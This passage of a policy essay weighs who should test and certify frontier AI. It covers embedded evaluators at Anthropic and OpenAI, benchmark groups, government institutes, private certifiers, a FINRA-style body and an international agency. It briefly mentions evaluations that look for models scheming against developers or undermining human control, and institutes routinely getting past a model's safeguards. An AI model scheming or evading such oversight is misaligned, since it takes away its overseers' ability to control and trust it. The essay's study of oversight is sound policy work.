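An obvious objection to letting the developer run the test is that it gains or loses from the result and often wrote the standard too. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered the danger that its models might automate AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, checked that part of the report using confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's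 own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further in November. In her reading, Anthropic had already crossed a later threshold, for "dramatic acceleration", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The thresholds leave room for judgement, so Anthropic could have reached its conclusions honestly, but these disagreements show why outsiders should have a chance to dispute them in public. Outside review can also improve a developer's own work. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's previous report. The second covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make.

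### Outsiders inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". The evaluators at both companies would examine safety, not award a certificate, but their experience would show how much an outside examiner can get a company to accept.

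The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators have no significant other business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. They should see what senior staff doing similar work can see, talk to employees in private and report directly to the board. They should also have protection against lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The company could remove secrets before publication, but only for a limited time and for narrow reasons. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations soon signed the document, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Arvind Narayanan and Miles Brundage.

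Accenture, Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, would have trouble meeting the condition about other business, because the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help large customers use Claude. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

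Publication was the hardest thing to negotiate. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

By December, work had begun at both companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had started. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November. They were METR; Apollo Research, which looks for models that scheme against their developers; Transluce, which studies how AI agents behave; and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. The biosecurity group SecureBio is working with Anthropic on a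 smaller scale.

| Evaluator | Work | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of the company's own risk staff | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture; Anthropic can remove secrets but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models undermine human control | Selected models and data; approved employees |
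| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing the company's own alignment tests | One set of tests |
| METR at OpenAI | One study of the largest reinforcement-learning run, another of monitoring | One training run in the first study |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Looks for problems inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports the terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the four OpenAI projects, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises all four.

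Anthropic's arrangement is closer than OpenAI's to what the two chief executives promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

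Apollo's rule on conversations could matter even more. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. A worried engineer could therefore alert Apollo to a problem that Apollo might be unable to describe to the public.

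Employees may also be afraid to talk. Before OpenAI announced the assessors, it fired three people who worked on safety, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputed this, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which appears to be a reposted CNBC report.

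Even an evaluator with deep access may have to ask the public to take its findings on trust. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could have helped competitors speed up too and so increased the risk. He also describes the study as separate from the embedded programme, so it can't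 be counted as that programme's first result.

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for these evaluations, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. This avoids the usual problem of evaluators being paid by the companies they test, but METR still needs those companies' permission. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike an AI company, a bank can't choose its examiner or end the visit.

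The White House accord of September added a promise of outside auditors but no legal duty to hire them. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the accord's six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Independent committees of their boards would aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI counts its four assessors towards the accord, but the group as a whole had not yet fulfilled the promise.

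### A benchmark organisation

Unlike the embedded evaluators, ARC Prize and Epoch AI already test ability. They can work quickly, publish their methods and compare companies under the same conditions. Neither needs a law to do this, and a developer can't suppress its score once they have published it.

Outside testers may not be independent of the companies whose models they test. Epoch AI released its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. In December, when OpenAI announced an impressive score for its o3 model, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. In January 2025, Epoch explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and admitted that it should have pressed harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the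 solutions, but had verbally agreed not to train on them.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. Epoch prepared a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and tested the public version of o3 itself in April 2025. The model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used a more powerful setup and a different set of problems, which could explain the gap. However, a certifier couldn't ask a losing competitor to accept the verdict of a test that another candidate had paid for.

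ARC Prize has a different interest, because its founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, also founded a laboratory in January 2025, Ndea, which hopes to build AGI by a route other than large language models. If large language models reached AGI first, Ndea's approach would look less necessary. DAF-AGI's auditor would record this interest, though it would be unfair to infer bias from it, since ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores.

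Benchmark organisations also have limited access to models and no legal authority. ARC Prize tests a commercial model by sending questions to the company's computers, much as a customer would, so it can't inspect the training data. Its verdict isn't legally binding, and developers have no formal right to appeal it. These weaknesses matter far more if passing the test creates a legal duty than if it only earns a public title.

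### A government institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both recruit technical staff and test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Taxpayers fund them, so a developer can't cut their budget after a bad result, and they can work with classified information that a private tester couldn't see.

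Companies have given both institutes access voluntarily. In 2024 the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and found that they could routinely get round its built-in safeguards. They had no power to stop the release, and they published their findings in November, about four weeks after Anthropic had put the model on sale.

The European Commission's AI Office has more legal power. Under the AI Act it can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model and its source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The rules on access before release are vaguer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice calls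 for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means. They warn that evaluators often get too little access, information and time, and propose a common way to describe different levels of access.

Governments, however, have their own interests. When the Commerce Department renamed the American institute, it also told the institute to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An agency with that task would find it awkward to refuse a certificate to an American company while a Chinese competitor waited for one. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

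That precedent is also the best reply to the objection. A legislature can give a testing agency a single task, a fixed budget and a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss. This won't remove politics entirely, but voters can replace politicians, which they can't do with the board of a private laboratory.

### Private certifiers with a government licence

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a market of private certifiers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license the certifiers, and each would write and enforce its own safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join one, and those that joined and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If a certifier was careless, the commission could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified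 would then lose their protection.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan. As introduced, it would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and would have given a certified developer a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage. The bill stalled in committee that year.

The attraction of private certifiers is their speed and expertise. They can pay salaries that governments can't, and several could try different methods, whereas a single agency's mistakes would affect everyone. Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to seek certification even if it isn't compulsory.

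Competition could also make the certifiers lenient, especially if the developers pay them, as medical device manufacturers do in Europe. Suppose there are five certifiers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. A developer that tries all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9^5). Real certifiers would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the figure, but a developer could also identify the most lenient one and go there first. The certificate would then weaken an injured customer's case against the developer.

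Supporters can answer that the commission would watch for this, but it would need to do more. It could assign each developer a certifier, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat, and require developers to disclose every failed attempt.

A more modest approach is to regulate the auditors. California's AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept complaints. In Illinois, House Bill 3506 of 2025 proposed that large developers hire an outside auditor every year. Both bills concern safety and conduct, and neither would determine whether a system has general intelligence.

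### A regulator paid for by the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join, and most of FINRA's money comes from those firms. Members of the public outnumber industry representatives on its board. It writes rules, inspects firms and runs exams. The main exam for new brokers has 125 scored questions and a pass mark of 72%. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. A broker who loses a case can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

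In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests starting with a voluntary version. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that reached certain scores on them would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would share it for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test for cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The industry would probably provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Smaller developers would be exempt unless they built a frontier model.

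Of the proposals, this one comes closest to an official certificate of ability, because scores on general benchmarks would determine which models had to take the safety test. Nobody would have to define AGI. The body would update the thresholds regularly, so "Frontier-class" would mean roughly "among today's most capable models".

Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to be prestigious, but it would also bring duties, so some companies would try to avoid it. The body would therefore need the power to test models that companies had not submitted.

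Thirty days could also be too short. METR's study at Anthropic took 11 weeks, although it examined a whole research programme rather than one model. A body with standard tests, plenty of computers and permanent staff could work faster.

The more serious worry is that the companies paying for the body would come to control it. Hassabis leads one of the laboratories it would regulate, and he wants those laboratories to help develop the first tests. FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. A 2009 review for its board found that it had failed to act effectively on warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion. But public funding wouldn't necessarily have helped. The SEC's own inspector general found that SEC staff had suspected Stanford since 1997 but had done little for years.

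Hassabis partly answers this by proposing that the body build its own expertise and write secret tests without the laboratories' help. A compulsory levy would be safer than a fee negotiated with each developer, since no company could save money by complaining about a verdict. Government supervision would still be essential. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't make the final decision on who may do business. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the American market would face the same challenge, particularly if it also coordinated a slowdown among competitors, as Hassabis suggests it might.

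### An international body

A model certified in the United States can be available in Kenya the same day, but Kenyans have no say in the American standard. An international certifier could give them a say and spare developers from putting their models through a different test in every country.

In 2025 a panel of experts reported on AGI to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the assembly's former presidents. The panel's chair was Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, an international network of researchers who study the future. The panel recommended an observatory to track progress towards AGI, a system of certification for "secure and trustworthy AGI", a UN convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency. The certificate would cover a system's safety, not whether it is AGI, but the panel would still have to define AGI to know which systems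 needed one.

The panel mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a possible model, but recognised that AGI would be harder to govern. Countries that sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. For the most sensitive material, it aims to detect the loss of that amount within about a month. Its 35-member board can report a country to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish anyone itself.

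An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would be better at checking a limit on training than at deciding whether a model was AGI. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and every country that measures a sample properly should get about the same answer, but they have no comparable way to measure general intelligence. Computing power is the closest equivalent to plutonium, since chips are physical objects and a large data centre is hard to hide. However, a trained model fits on a few hard drives, and a thief could copy it in hours.

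An international testing body would also depend on the cooperation of the countries with the most to lose. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Supporters can reply that the IAEA learned from Iraq. From 1997 it asked countries to accept wider inspections, including of undeclared sites. Even imperfect inspections can give a government some confidence that its rivals are keeping their promises.

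Whether the body protects definitional sovereignty depends largely on how it makes decisions. If it just adopted a standard from Washington or Beijing, smaller countries would still be using someone else's threshold. They would need seats on the committee that revised the standard, and the right to apply it themselves or to leave.

### Splitting the job

The candidates have different weaknesses:

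| Candidate | Interest in the result | Access | Money | Legal force | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Direct | Complete | Its own | None for outsiders | None |
| Benchmark organisation | Depends on its funders and founders | Usually a customer's | Donations and clients | None | None |
| Government institute | Political | Voluntary in Britain and the US; the EU can demand it | Taxes | Strong in the EU | Courts, where it has legal powers |
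| Licensed private certifier | Wants repeat business | Agreed with the developer | Probably developers | Affects lawsuits | Would depend on the law |
| FINRA-style body | Depends on the industry | Voluntary, then compulsory | Mostly industry | Could block sales | Government agency, then courts |
| International body | Member states' interests | Whatever states allow | Member states | Through its members | Not yet designed |

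A government could give the standard, the test and the appeals to separate bodies, so that a weakness in one would not affect the whole process. Sport handles doping in roughly this way. The World Anti-Doping Agency writes the rules, accredited laboratories analyse the samples, and athletes can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. An athlete who fails a test can also ask the laboratory to check a second sample. The court has overruled the agency, halving a four-year ban on Russia in 2020.

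Splitting the job did not prevent cheating at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where the head of the Russian laboratory helped to swap athletes' samples. A dishonest tester can undermine a good rule and a fair court, so somebody also has to check the testers.

For AI, a public body could write the standard, with members from outside the industry and from countries that would use it. It would publish the pass mark before anyone took the test. A separate office could assign testers at random and pay them from a levy on all large developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a useful method for them, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluators try to prove them wrong. A third body would hear appeals, and its members would need to see the evidence the developer had removed from the public report. This would give outsiders a second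 opinion on METR's problem with redactions.

An appeal could consist of one retest, run by a different team with new questions. Allowing more would let a developer keep trying until it passed by luck. During the appeal, the rules should favour whichever arrangement would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong. A developer appealing against a safety restriction should obey it in the meantime, and one appealing against the refusal of a title should go without the title.

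Dividing the work among three bodies would be slower than giving it to one, and each could blame the others when something went wrong. The bodies might also be less separate than they looked, because so few people can do the work. METR is already evaluating both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express reports that negotiators discussed barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but it would leave even fewer people to run the tests or judge an appeal.

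A purely public title wouldn't require separate bodies. ARC Prize or a similar organisation could award it under published rules, as long as it disclosed its funding and its founders' interests, and anyone who disagreed could run another test. Separate bodies are justified when a verdict can keep a product off the market or determine who pays for an injury. The official proposals for such verdicts all concern safety.
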